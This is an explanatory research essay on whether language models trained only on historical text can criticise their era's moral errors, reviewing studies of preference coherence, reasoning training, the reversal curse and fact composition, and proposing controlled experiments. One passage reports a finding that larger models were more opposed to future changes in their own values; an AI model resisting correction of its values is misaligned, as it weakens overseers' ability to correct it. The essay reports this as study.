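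A consistent model may still criticise its era poorly. If talkie defended segregation in schools, trains and hospitals alike, it would pass a consistency test. Conflicts between values within the period's own text make better tests.

### Coherence of preferences

A model's choices are coherent if they all fit a single ranking. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 percent. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. Cycles were rarer in more capable models, and the largest models had them in less than 1 percent of sets.

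The researchers also tested how well a single scale of value could predict each model's choices. Each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in value into a probability. The predictions became more accurate as models became more capable. Many of the results compare models by their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so they don't separate the effect of parameters from that of training data.

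In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in 20 models that had to carry out the task they chose. Several of those models tended to pick the option in a certain position, so the researchers corrected for this when measuring preference strength. But high coherence doesn't always require a very large model. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking correctly predicted 93.6 percent of new choices by Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, compared with an average of 94.4 percent for all seven models tested.

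Models did less well on a harder test. For *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote 100 ladders of seven statements, each more desirable than the one before. A ladder might run from a drug that eases a disease to one that cures it. Models chose between every rung and each of 30 unrelated statements. A ladder counted as coherent against a statement if the model never chose a higher rung less often than a lower one. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 Nano was coherent in 25.3 percent of these ladder-statement pairs, the larger Mini in 54.1 percent and the full-size model in 41.3 percent. Turning reasoning on raised all three scores, but Mini's was still the highest. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the methods companies use to train small models from large ones may make the small ones more coherent.

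*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) also found limited coherence. It tested eight models on six kinds of trade-off, and the intensity of the scenario had a statistically significant effect on the model's choice in only 23 of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off.

A pretrained model's preferences need not be coherent, because it imitates many people. Suppose a third of authors rank three policies A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Each author is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If a model gave the majority view on each pair, its preferences would be circular.

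Coherent preferences can also be morally objectionable. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also found that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their own values. If the same is true of models trained on historical text, larger ones might defend their era's values more firmly.

### Why a higher score may be recall

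These results don't transfer directly to talkie or GPT-1900, because modern training text contains modern ethics. A modern model can score well on a bias test by repeating what people have written online about stereotypes. A larger model can store more of that material, so its score may rise even if its moral reasoning is no better.

The tests are often in the training text too. Several of the dilemmas that Kasat and colleagues used, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, have appeared in psychology textbooks for decades. Takemoto argues that memorisation cannot explain the Moral Machine results, because the nine factors combine into far too many scenarios to memorise. But newspapers widely reported that people preferred to save the young over the old, larger groups over smaller ones, and humans over animals, and a model that had read this could apply it to scenarios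 it had never seen.

Post-training is a second problem, because human raters tend to reward answers that mention rights, dignity and the avoidance of harm. Nearly all the models in these studies had been trained this way. Takemoto preferred such versions because pretrained models often respond unreliably to conversational prompts, so the resulting curve describes how size affects models after post-training. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more alike as the models became more capable, and suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. If so, larger models trained on text from one period would converge on the values of that period.

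### What carries over to models of 3 to 13 billion parameters

Ganguli and colleagues' larger models scored higher for stereotyping on BBQ, and of the results here, this is the least open to the objection about recall. More feedback training lowered the score, so neither modern ethics in the corpus nor the reward for expressing it can explain why the score rose with size. Imitation easily explains the rise, since a larger model learns more of the associations in its text. The link between pronouns and jobs, however, was about as strong in small models as in large ones. Still, enlarging a period-trained model may make its unprompted answers more prejudiced.

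The ability to act on an instruction is also still partial evidence about scale. The 175-billion-parameter model could avoid gendered pronouns on request, but it could also match any proportion of male and female pronouns that a prompt specified, which requires no moral knowledge. Tests of coherence are weaker evidence. They score all stable rankings equally, modern or not, but post-training may have produced the stability. *MoReBench* is still useful as a negative result, because recall should have helped the larger models, yet they did not outscore the smaller ones before the correction for length.

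The threshold differs across these studies. With modern training, 3.8 billion parameters were enough for a model to reduce its bias on request, 8 billion to justify choices by general principles, and 9 billion to rank outcomes coherently. The last two figures are only the smallest sizes the researchers are known to have tested, so the minimum could be lower. If talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, fails at one of these tasks, its size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Size remains a plausible explanation for such a failure in GPT-1900 or Ranke-4B, which have 3 to 4 billion.

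However, parameter count can be a poor guide to ability, because modern models are trained on far more text than talkie was. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times talkie's total. On HellaSwag, talkie only matched the 1.55-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. The models closest to GPT-2 XL's size in Liu and colleagues' study either got worse when asked to avoid bias or couldn't answer in the required format. Judged by ability rather than size, talkie may be below the level that self-correction requires. The comparison is rough, since talkie's chat version was trained to follow instructions, unlike GPT-2.

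None of the tasks required a conclusion missing from the training text, so the studies don't establish a threshold for extension or rejection. They do suggest a simple preliminary test. An experimenter could give talkie the pronoun sentences with occupations of the 1920s, such as typist and surgeon, and ask it to assume nothing about a worker's sex in one condition and to use "she" nine times in ten in another. If it could do neither, its failure to criticise segregation would reveal little about its values, because it would be too weak at following instructions. If it could match the proportion but not set aside the assumption about sex, the experimenter could give talkie's modern twin the same post-training and repeat both conditions on it. If the twin succeeded, that would rule out parameter count as the obstacle and point to the period text.

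## Training a period model to reason without modern content

A period-trained model may follow instructions well but still have had little practice at working through problems, because many authors publish their conclusions without the reasoning that led to them. To test for a reasoning limit, an experimenter can give the model that practice through reinforcement learning, then check whether its moral judgments change.

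*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes out its working, followed by a final answer. A program gives a reward of 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the average reward. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms for this, the adjustment after each attempt is proportional to

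(R − b) ∇ ln π(o | q)

where q is the problem, o is everything the model wrote, π(o | q) is the probability it gave to writing that, R is the reward and b is the average reward over comparable attempts. The term ∇ ln π(o | q) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the same output more likely. Suppose the model attempts a sum eight times and gets it right twice, so that b is 0.25. Training makes each correct output more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each wrong one less likely, with a weight of 0.25. The working gets credit along with the answer, so useful habits such as checking a subtotal tend to become more common.

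Arithmetic was the same in 1880 as it is now, so rewarding a model for correctly adding up a grocer's bill gives it no information about morality. If the model's moral verdicts change after this training, their content probably comes from the period corpus. That inference fails if any part of the training favours modern moral opinions. For example, if a judge model gave higher marks to humane answers, the model would learn to sound humane, and nobody could tell how much of the change came from better reasoning.

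### GPT-1900 and the physics of the twentieth century

The closest existing experiment is in physics. In *Machina Mirabilis* (2026), Hla tested whether GPT-1900 could reach ideas from relativity and quantum theory when told about the observations that led physicists to them.

Hla first trained the model further on physics texts, then on instruction pairs that a modern language model had written. Attempts to make it a general reasoner failed. The names in Hla's list of experimental versions, *GPT-1900 Drafts*, suggest that Hla tried reinforcement learning on mathematics, fine-tuning on reasoning examples in the style of DeepSeek's R1 model, and Intuitor, a method that rewards a model for being confident. Intuitor would be a poor way to train a model for moral tests, because a period-trained model is probably most confident when it repeats what nearly all the writers in its training data believed.

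Hla then concentrated on physics. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version trained on observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light releases electrons from a metal only if the light's frequency is high enough. The model had to reason about why the old theory failed. A simple program can't grade such explanations, so Hla used a modern language model to grade them.

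The answers were mixed. In the better ones, the model wrote that light is made up of definite quantities of energy, or suggested that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, ideas that Einstein published in 1905 and 1907. Hla sees glimpses of intuition in these answers but considers the model too small to show meaningful reasoning.

The setup gives two more reasons to doubt the result. With its modern knowledge of physics, the judge could reward a phrase like "definite quantities" before the model had any argument for it, and repeated rewards would make the phrase more common. Hla also kept version 6 from training step 385, where its score on the physics evaluation peaked at 0.58. Using the same evaluation to choose the step makes the result look better than it would on new problems.

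Some of the ideas may also have been in the training text. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the version that Hla used as the foundation for the physics models had trained on physics texts up to 1905. Max Planck had already proposed in 1900 that matter emits and absorbs radiation in fixed amounts of energy. In *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla notes that the standard pretrained model had also seen some other text from after 1900, and describes a separate series of models built on a stricter corpus.

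Hla found that extra training on period physics made the model favour classical concepts more, as the imitation argument predicts. In the same way, a thousand more Victorian sermons on the duties of servants might make a model favour domestic hierarchy more. One result about physics is weak evidence about morality, but it is a reason to change the training objective as well as add text.

The physics models are also poorly suited to moral questions. Hla filtered the models' 32,489 instruction examples to remove strong opinions, political positions and "period-inappropriate moral judgments". If such a model never criticised child labour, the filter could be the reason. Hla also warns readers to expect version 6 to do well only on physics prompts. There seem to be no published results on how the reinforcement learning changed its moral answers.

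### Talkie's training by preference

Talkie's post-training also relied on a modern judge, but it rewarded something other than reasoning. Levine and colleagues generated prompts that asked talkie to summarise documents, answer requests for information and keep up a conversation. They then used online direct preference optimisation, in which the model writes new replies during training and learns from comparisons between them. If the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, prefers reply a to reply b, the standard form of the method reduces

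−ln σ(β [ln(π(a) / π₀(a)) − ln(π(b) / π₀(b))])

Here π is the probability under the current model and π₀ the probability under a reference copy, usually saved before this stage. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from the copy. The quantity falls as the model makes a more probable relative to b than the copy did.

The formula doesn't require a to be correct. If Claude preferred a reply that was clear, polite and tolerant, talkie would learn to be clearer, more polite and more tolerant. Levine and colleagues accept that such feedback "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". Claude's ratings of talkie's instruction-following rose, but this doesn't show that talkie got better at reasoning. To avoid Claude's influence, an experiment should start from the pretrained version of talkie, which the team released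 separately.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

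Suppose a model solves one problem 50 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time. After training, it solves the easier one 90 percent of the time and the harder one never. With one attempt at each, its average success rate rises from 26 to 45 percent. With 64 attempts at each, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, the average falls from 86 to 50 percent. The training has made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

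Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models with few attempts at problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but the original models caught up and often overtook them with many. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar crossover in Qwen3-14B. Training raised its single-attempt success rate by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its success rate over 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. In a test of 30 problems, that fall would amount to one problem, so this result is weak evidence by itself.

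*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why the standard method has trouble going further. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards equal their average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has about a 0.8 percent chance of succeeding at least once in eight. The paper argues that training on easier problems before harder ones can overcome this.

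*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence for new abilities. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The trained model solved some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it made. A more recent paper, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), takes a position between the two camps. Earlier studies had found that pretrained models already backtrack and check their work. The 2026 paper attributes the gain on hard competition problems to a few decisions that the original model would not make.

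Both sides of this dispute are compatible with the view that limited reasoning holds a period-trained model back. If mathematical training leads talkie to extend a principle to a new practice, the corpus contained enough for it to do so, whether the training created the ability or drew it out. The difference affects how to describe what the pretrained model lacked. To test this, an experimenter could sample 3,000 answers from the model before the reasoning training. If a few contained the extended argument, the model could already produce it and the training made it more common. If none did, but 5 percent of the trained model's answers did, the training probably added something, although the original rate could have been too low to detect.

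Period-trained models could also help settle the general dispute. Luo and colleagues note that such models are less likely to do well on modern reasoning tests through memorisation. With a modern model, it is often hard to tell whether reinforcement learning improved its reasoning or helped it recall a published solution.

### Whether reasoning training changes moral positions

No one seems to have published a comparison of a model's moral judgments before and after training only on mathematics or logic. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of training.

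*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) compares versions of a model after supervised training, which teaches a model to copy example answers, on different sets of examples. Training on general helpfulness examples lowered the model's score on the English part of MORU, a test of moral reasoning under uncertainty, by 25.5 percentage points. Training on programming examples was associated with better moral reasoning in English, which suggests that text without moral content can affect performance on moral tests. The gains did not carry over to Hindi, partly because the versions differed in how often they answered in the language of the prompt. The scores measure the quality of moral reasoning, so a model could improve without changing its position on any issue.

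*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how pretrained models and their post-trained versions represent the five kinds of moral concern described by moral foundations theory, such as fairness and loyalty. After pretraining alone, each concern corresponded to a distinct direction in the models' internal activity. Post-training strengthened, weakened or shifted these directions, in ways that varied between model families, but did not create them. By analogy, reasoning training might change how a period-trained model uses the moral concepts in its corpus, but would be unlikely to supply new ones. The analogy is loose because a model can represent fairness clearly and still defend an unfair practice.

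A clean experiment has to avoid rewarding moral reasoning directly, because the reward would teach a period-trained model the moral standards that the experimenter wants to see it reach unaided. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) uses this kind of reward. It trains three models on a repeated game in which two players can each cooperate with or betray the other. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores the model's moral reasoning from 0 to 4, partly by how consistently it follows an ethics of duty. The researchers have not checked these scores against human moral judgments.

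The GPT-5.4 models that Ajayi and colleagues tested ranked outcomes more coherently with reasoning turned on. This hints at what training a period model to reason might do, although letting an existing model reason before answering is different from training it to reason. OpenAI had also already post-trained the models on modern values, so the result doesn't show how reasoning would affect a model with the values of 1930.

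### A cleaner experiment

The training problems should have answers that a program can check and that do not depend on anyone's opinion. Such problems can come from arithmetic, geometry and logic, and a program can generate as many as the experimenter needs. Examples include adding up a bill in pounds, shillings and pence, finding the missing angle of a triangle, and answering a question such as "All the red boxes are heavy. No heavy box is in the cellar. Can a red box be in the cellar?"

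The problems should use only the period's vocabulary and leave out social roles, since a puzzle about masters and servants might teach the model something about their relations. To show the model how to set out its working, the experimenter could use solutions from old arithmetic books, editions of Euclid and Lewis Carroll's *Symbolic Logic* of 1896. Examples written by a modern reasoning model would be easier to obtain but would introduce that model's habits. The early problems must be easy enough for the model to solve some. The question and working must also fit together in the model's context window, which is only 2,048 tokens for GPT-1900.

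Some puzzles should require the model to check whether several statements can all be true at once, since moral criticism often begins with that step. The statements should be consistent in half of these puzzles. The experimenter should keep toll disputes and other matched non-moral cases out of training to test whether the skill transfers to everyday situations.

The experimenter would test the model on the value conflicts last, after training that never rewarded answers to them. Performance on unseen puzzles can determine when to stop training, but performance on the value conflicts must not. The experimenter would ask about each conflict in two ways. One prompt would state the principle and the relevant facts, such as that posts should go to the best teacher and that married women taught well during the war. The other would only describe the practice and ask whether it is right. If the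 trained model succeeds with the first prompt but not the second, it can combine the premises when the prompt states them but doesn't recall them when they are needed.

### Controls for other effects of training

Any further training can change how a model answers, even if its reasoning stays the same, so the experimenter needs at least two control models. One would receive the same amount of further training on ordinary period text. The other would attempt the same puzzles but receive rewards at random.

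The training run with random rewards matters because such rewards can raise a model's score by themselves. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained much less from such rewards, or nothing. If talkie's success on value conflicts rose by 18 points after puzzle training and by 5 points after training with random rewards, only the 13-point difference would be evidence that learning to reason helped.

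Researchers should train talkie's modern twin with the same recipe. If the twin improves on puzzles and toll disputes but talkie doesn't, a problem with the period text, such as scanning errors or a lack of worked examples, may be preventing talkie from learning to reason. The twin is less useful for testing the value conflicts themselves because its training text may already contain modern criticisms of the practices.

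The developer ricdomolm has already shown that this kind of comparison is practical. In *talkie-1930-coder* and *talkie-web-coder*, ricdomolm fine-tuned talkie and its twin on the same kind of data, 100,000 records of AI agents working on software problems. Talkie then solved 4.48 percent of 446 real software problems, and the twin solved 5.75 percent. The difference is uncertain, because talkie solved between 16 and 23 problems in each of its five test runs, and the twin solved between 23 and 31 in each of its three. However, this supervised training used modern text, so the resulting model would be unsuitable for a moral test.

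The experimenter must also check for learned contrarianism, a habit of rejecting whatever is widely accepted. Hla's physics training could easily produce this, because it presented observations that the accepted theory could not explain. A model might learn always to say that the theory has failed. It might then condemn segregated schools only because they were widely accepted.

To check whether the model has learned to recognise value conflicts or only to object more often, the experimenter would mix real conflicts with practices that only look inconsistent, such as a railway requiring good eyesight of its drivers but not of its clerks. Suppose that before training the model objects to 10 percent of the real conflicts and 5 percent of the apparent ones. If those figures rise to 60 and 55 percent, it has mostly learned to object, whereas a rise to 60 and 8 percent means it has learned to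 tell the two apart. The experimenter could also check whether the model starts to reject well-supported claims from its period, such as that vaccination protects against smallpox.

### Interpreting the results

The table shows the most likely explanation for each pattern of change, compared with the control models.

| Unseen puzzles | Toll disputes | Value conflicts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
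| Better | Better | Better | The model had the premises but wasn't combining them |
| Better | Better | Unchanged | It lacks a premise, or has learned to excuse the practice |
| Better | Unchanged | Unchanged | It learned to solve puzzles but not to reason more generally |
| Better | Unchanged | Better | It is repeating a dissenter's argument or has become contrarian |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | The training failed to improve its reasoning |

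If all three improve and the model passes the check for contrarianism, then training on imitation alone had limited its answers to those questions. In that case, the period text contained enough information to criticise the practices tested, and the model could do so once its training rewarded something other than predicting what authors wrote. This would not show that the model could reject an assumption all its authors shared.

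When only the value conflicts stay unchanged, the experimenter can test the model on each premise separately. If it can't answer whether married women taught well during the war, it lacks a fact. If its answers include the facts and affirm the principle but still defend the dismissals, it has probably learned the era's habit of making an exception there. That would be this experiment's best evidence for a limit that better reasoning doesn't remove, at least at that model size.

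A failure in GPT-1900 would be much harder to interpret because the model has only 3.29 billion parameters. *nanochat-d34-rl* describes a modern model with 2.2 billion parameters, built with the same family of software. Reinforcement learning raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 13.3 to 23.1 percent. A model of this size can therefore benefit from such training, but this one still got more than three quarters of the problems wrong. Its scores on the ARC science questions fell slightly, so there is no sign that the improvement spread to other subjects.

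That modern model was also much stronger before reinforcement learning, scoring about 54 percent on ARC-Challenge, while GPT-1900 did no better than guessing in Luo and colleagues' tests. If GPT-1900 failed to learn the puzzles, the cause could be its size, its smaller and noisier corpus, or the training recipe. If it learned them but its moral judgements did not change, a larger model might still transfer the skill to moral questions. Talkie is therefore the better subject. Running the same recipe on period-trained models of several sizes would show whether transfer increases with size.

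## What controlled corpora show about the errors a model keeps

Nobody can list everything in a historical corpus, so an experimenter can't be certain that an argument is missing from it. Researchers who write the corpus themselves know exactly what a model could have learned. They can change the model's size, the amount of text or the kind of error, and see which matters. The closest experiments use mathematics and invented people, and one of them bears directly on why a model might keep its era's mistakes.

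### Random errors and coherent errors

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, asked which answer a model favours when its corpus contains both correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. Each corpus had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Every problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a false one, with the working written out in English.

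In one version of the corpus, the false solutions contained random slips, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In the other, all the false solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. Errors of the second kind are coherent, because anyone who works out the rule can predict the false answers. Krestnikov trained models with 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million parameters on each version, using four random starting points per size.

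Pair accuracy, the obvious way to score such a model, is the fraction of problems on which it gives the correct solution a higher probability than a single false one. This measure is misleading when an error can take several forms. Suppose half the solutions to a problem in the corpus are correct and the rest are divided equally among ten errors. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50 percent and each false one 5 percent. It therefore gets a perfect score on this problem, although it is as likely to produce a false solution as the correct one.

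Krestnikov therefore listed every false solution that the error-generating program could have produced for a problem, and calculated the aggregate share:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

In the example, this share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50 percent. A model that only copies frequencies would get 50 percent however many forms the error can take, so a clearly higher share shows a preference for the correct solution.

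| Parameters | Random errors, pair accuracy | Random errors, share | Coherent errors, share | Coherent errors, share for solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59.0 percent of the probability, 9 points more than copying would give it. The same model's pair accuracy was 37 points above chance, which overstates the effect about fourfold. For the smaller models, pair accuracy suggested a strong preference for correct solutions, but the share of probability given to those solutions showed no preference.

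The smallest models' shares are low partly because of the measure, since small models assign some probability to strings that never occurred in training. On a related corpus with no errors, the correct answer's share should have been 100 percent, but it was 64.1 percent at 3.5 million parameters and 99.7 percent at 86 million. The measure could therefore miss a slight preference in the smallest models. On a second corpus, made with a different generator, the preference appeared from 12 million parameters and reached 59.4 percent at 86 million.

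With coherent errors, the correct solution had no advantage at any size. The shares fell a little below 50 percent mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get higher probability. Krestnikov found the same thing in ordinary prose by consistently replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of true and altered paragraphs gave the true one a higher probability in only 45.9 to 48.7 percent of pairs. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each paragraph had only one false version.

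The balance between the two systems also mattered. The smallest model favoured the false solution in 72 percent of pairs when coherent false solutions made up 60 percent of the mathematical corpus, and in 90 percent of pairs when they made up 80 percent.

### Which errors lose ground

Krestnikov first explained the contrast in terms of compression. A model that predicts text well can also help store it in less space. Each random error needs its own entry, whereas a single false rule takes about as little space as the true one. If this explanation were right, the model should shift more probability to the correct rule when the false rule has more constants to store.

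To test this, Krestnikov used a false rule that added an offset to a product, taking the offset from a fixed table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. At 86 million parameters, the correct share was 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 percent respectively, so longer tables did not help the correct answer. In another experiment, with models of 3.5 million parameters, Krestnikov increased the number of competing false rules from one to two. Pair accuracy rose from 47 to 79 percent, but the correct share barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent. Krestnikov had used this rise in pair accuracy as the main evidence for compression in an earlier version of the paper, but has withdrawn the claim.

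The table with a single offset is an exception to the main result. Its rule is coherent because it always adds the same number, yet the correct solution's share was above 50 percent at every model size. The share fell from 62.6 percent in the smallest model to 55.6 percent in the largest. We would expect this decline if the imitation argument is right, since copying the corpus exactly would give 50 percent. The rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why this table's results differ.

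A related result suggests that models may be less likely to favour a false rule when it has to fit with other calculations. Krestnikov added checks that linked the coherent false answers to other kinds of problem. Models then favoured the correct solution in 60.5 to 70.9 percent of pairs, compared with about half without the checks. Only pair accuracy is available for this version, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

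Krestnikov also varied how predictable the errors were. Each false answer was again a product plus an offset, this time taken from a table of ten. The last digit of a number in the problem determined the offset, so a model could learn to predict the false answer. Krestnikov compared these errors with random errors and with a single false rule, in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters. The table gives the correct solution's share on new problems.

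| How the corpus chose the false answer | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| By one false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| By the last digit of a number | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was between 47.6 and 49.2 percent. Predictable errors therefore kept more probability than unpredictable ones. A sevenfold increase in parameters barely changed any of the results.

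A share below 50 percent may mean only that the models trained on predictable errors were less sure of their arithmetic, not that they had adopted the false system. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still got 65.1 percent of the probability against the one false answer that the corpus would have used. The random-error and predictable-error corpora also contained different problems, and the three largest model sizes had only two training runs per condition.

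### How far the analogy with moral error goes

An era's moral mistakes look more like coherent errors than random ones. A model can learn to predict the excuse about a married teacher's husband, whatever the teacher, town or year, but one inspector's private grudge against a teacher is much harder to predict. If moral text behaves like Krestnikov's mathematical text, pretraining could reduce the influence of such grudges but leave the marriage rule intact, even in a larger model.

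The analogy has serious limits. Krestnikov used no moral text, and the largest model was smaller than talkie. A program can check an arithmetic answer, and the corpus stated the correct answer as often as the false one, so the models had to choose between two systems that were both in their training data. For a critic of 1930, the better view might be rare or absent, and the results for unequal mixtures suggest that a rare view would do even worse.

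Moral errors could also be easier to correct than Krestnikov's false rules. The main corpora contained correct solutions alongside the rule a(b + c) = ab + c, but nothing else in them depended on that rule. The marriage rule, however, conflicts with the period's own principle of hiring on merit. The checks added in Krestnikov's experiment resemble this conflict, and they seemed to favour the correct answer.

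### Facts that models could recall in only one direction

Other controlled studies have found failures that persisted as models grew but disappeared or shrank when researchers changed something else. The best known is the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained existing models further on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". A model that had seen only this order could not answer "Who composed Abyssal Melodies?"

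GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time when the question followed the order used in training, and about zero percent of the time when the order was reversed. For reversed questions, the correct name was no more probable than a random one at any GPT-3 size tested, from 350 million parameters up. Paraphrasing each fact 30 times did not help, nor did increasing the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples. But if the prompt contained the fact, the models could reverse it easily.

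How well models handled reversed statements depended on the form of the training data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversal tasks. Another method hides words and trains the model to fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this works only if the hidden words sometimes include the name that the reversed question asks for, and that accuracy otherwise fell to zero. Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions as separate facts, so they had probably not learned a general rule for reversing a statement.

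Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters to answer about half of the reversed questions, up from almost none, without showing it any reversed facts. They added sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which contain no new information, to the training data. The model's accuracy was close to 100 percent when the names were single-token numbers but 10 percent when they were three tokens long.

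In 2023, someone who had varied only model size and the amount of text could reasonably have called this a structural limit. A small model later overcame part of it after a minor change to its data. If moral criticism also failed to improve with size and more text, that result could depend just as much on the form of the text. For example, if talkie learned about wartime schools from sentences that began with a teacher's name, it might fail to recall her when asked who had taught well. Putting the facts in the prompt avoids this problem.

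### Combining two facts

A model may also know two facts but fail to combine them. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained small models on 40,000 invented facts and on statements that each combined two of those facts, much as "Barack's wife was born in 1964" combines who his wife is with when she was born. The models had to answer without writing out any steps.

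The models soon learned their training examples almost perfectly, but at that point their best accuracy on new combinations was only 9.2 percent. After about 50 times as much training, accuracy on new combinations approached 100 percent, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. It happened only for facts that had already appeared in other combinations. For facts that the corpus had stated only on their own, accuracy was still zero after 2 million training steps.

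Larger models learned in fewer steps but had the same limit. Models trained on more facts had it too. A higher ratio of combined statements to single facts sped up learning. *Grokked Transformers* explains the limit by the order in which the model processes information. Its early layers look up the first fact and its later layers look up the second. If the corpus never uses a fact as a second step, storing it in the later layers would not improve the model's predictions during training.

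*Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) also found limited benefits from size. On a fixed set of facts, smaller models could reach the same minimum error as larger ones if they trained long enough. The number of parameters they needed grew with the complexity of the facts. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) questions the importance of very long training, reporting that grokking is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to develop the internal steps for combining facts.

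Changing the architecture helped more than increasing the model's size. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) passed information through the same four layers two or more times, so that a fact stored once was available for both reasoning steps. These models learned to combine facts that had never appeared in any combination. An ordinary eight-layer model, which used as much computation as two passes, never learned to do this.

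The latest results suggest that ordinary pretraining may undo some of this progress. Most of these experiments trained the model to predict only the final answer, whereas a language model learns to predict every token. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared the two methods using a new looped design. With answer-only training, the model's accuracy on facts never combined in training reached nearly 100 percent and stayed there. When the model had to predict every token, accuracy peaked at 78 percent on average, then declined in most runs, ending between 14 and 86 percent. A simpler looped model stayed below 2 percent with both methods, perhaps because this corpus had fewer combined statements for each fact.

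Period text may contain many facts of the kind these models could not combine. An inspector's report might record that a married woman taught well, although no author used this fact in an argument about the marriage rule. Talkie could then repeat the fact when asked but fail to apply it. This would be a failure of reasoning that extra parameters might not fix. Training the model to write out intermediate steps could still help, because it would have written down the first fact before it needed the second.

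### Inferring what no document states

Models can sometimes draw conclusions from evidence scattered across many documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five tasks. In one, the training examples gave only the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. Afterwards the model could identify the city as Paris without writing out any reasoning, although no example had named it. In some cases, training on the examples worked when putting the same examples in the prompt had failed.

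Size may have helped GPT-4 do better than GPT-3.5, but the two models also differ in training data and methods, and *Connecting the Dots* leaves a careful study of scale to future work. Both models had also been trained on a great deal of text about Paris beforehand. A period-trained model would need similar background knowledge to recognise a pattern in, say, thousands of separate reports of injuries at work.

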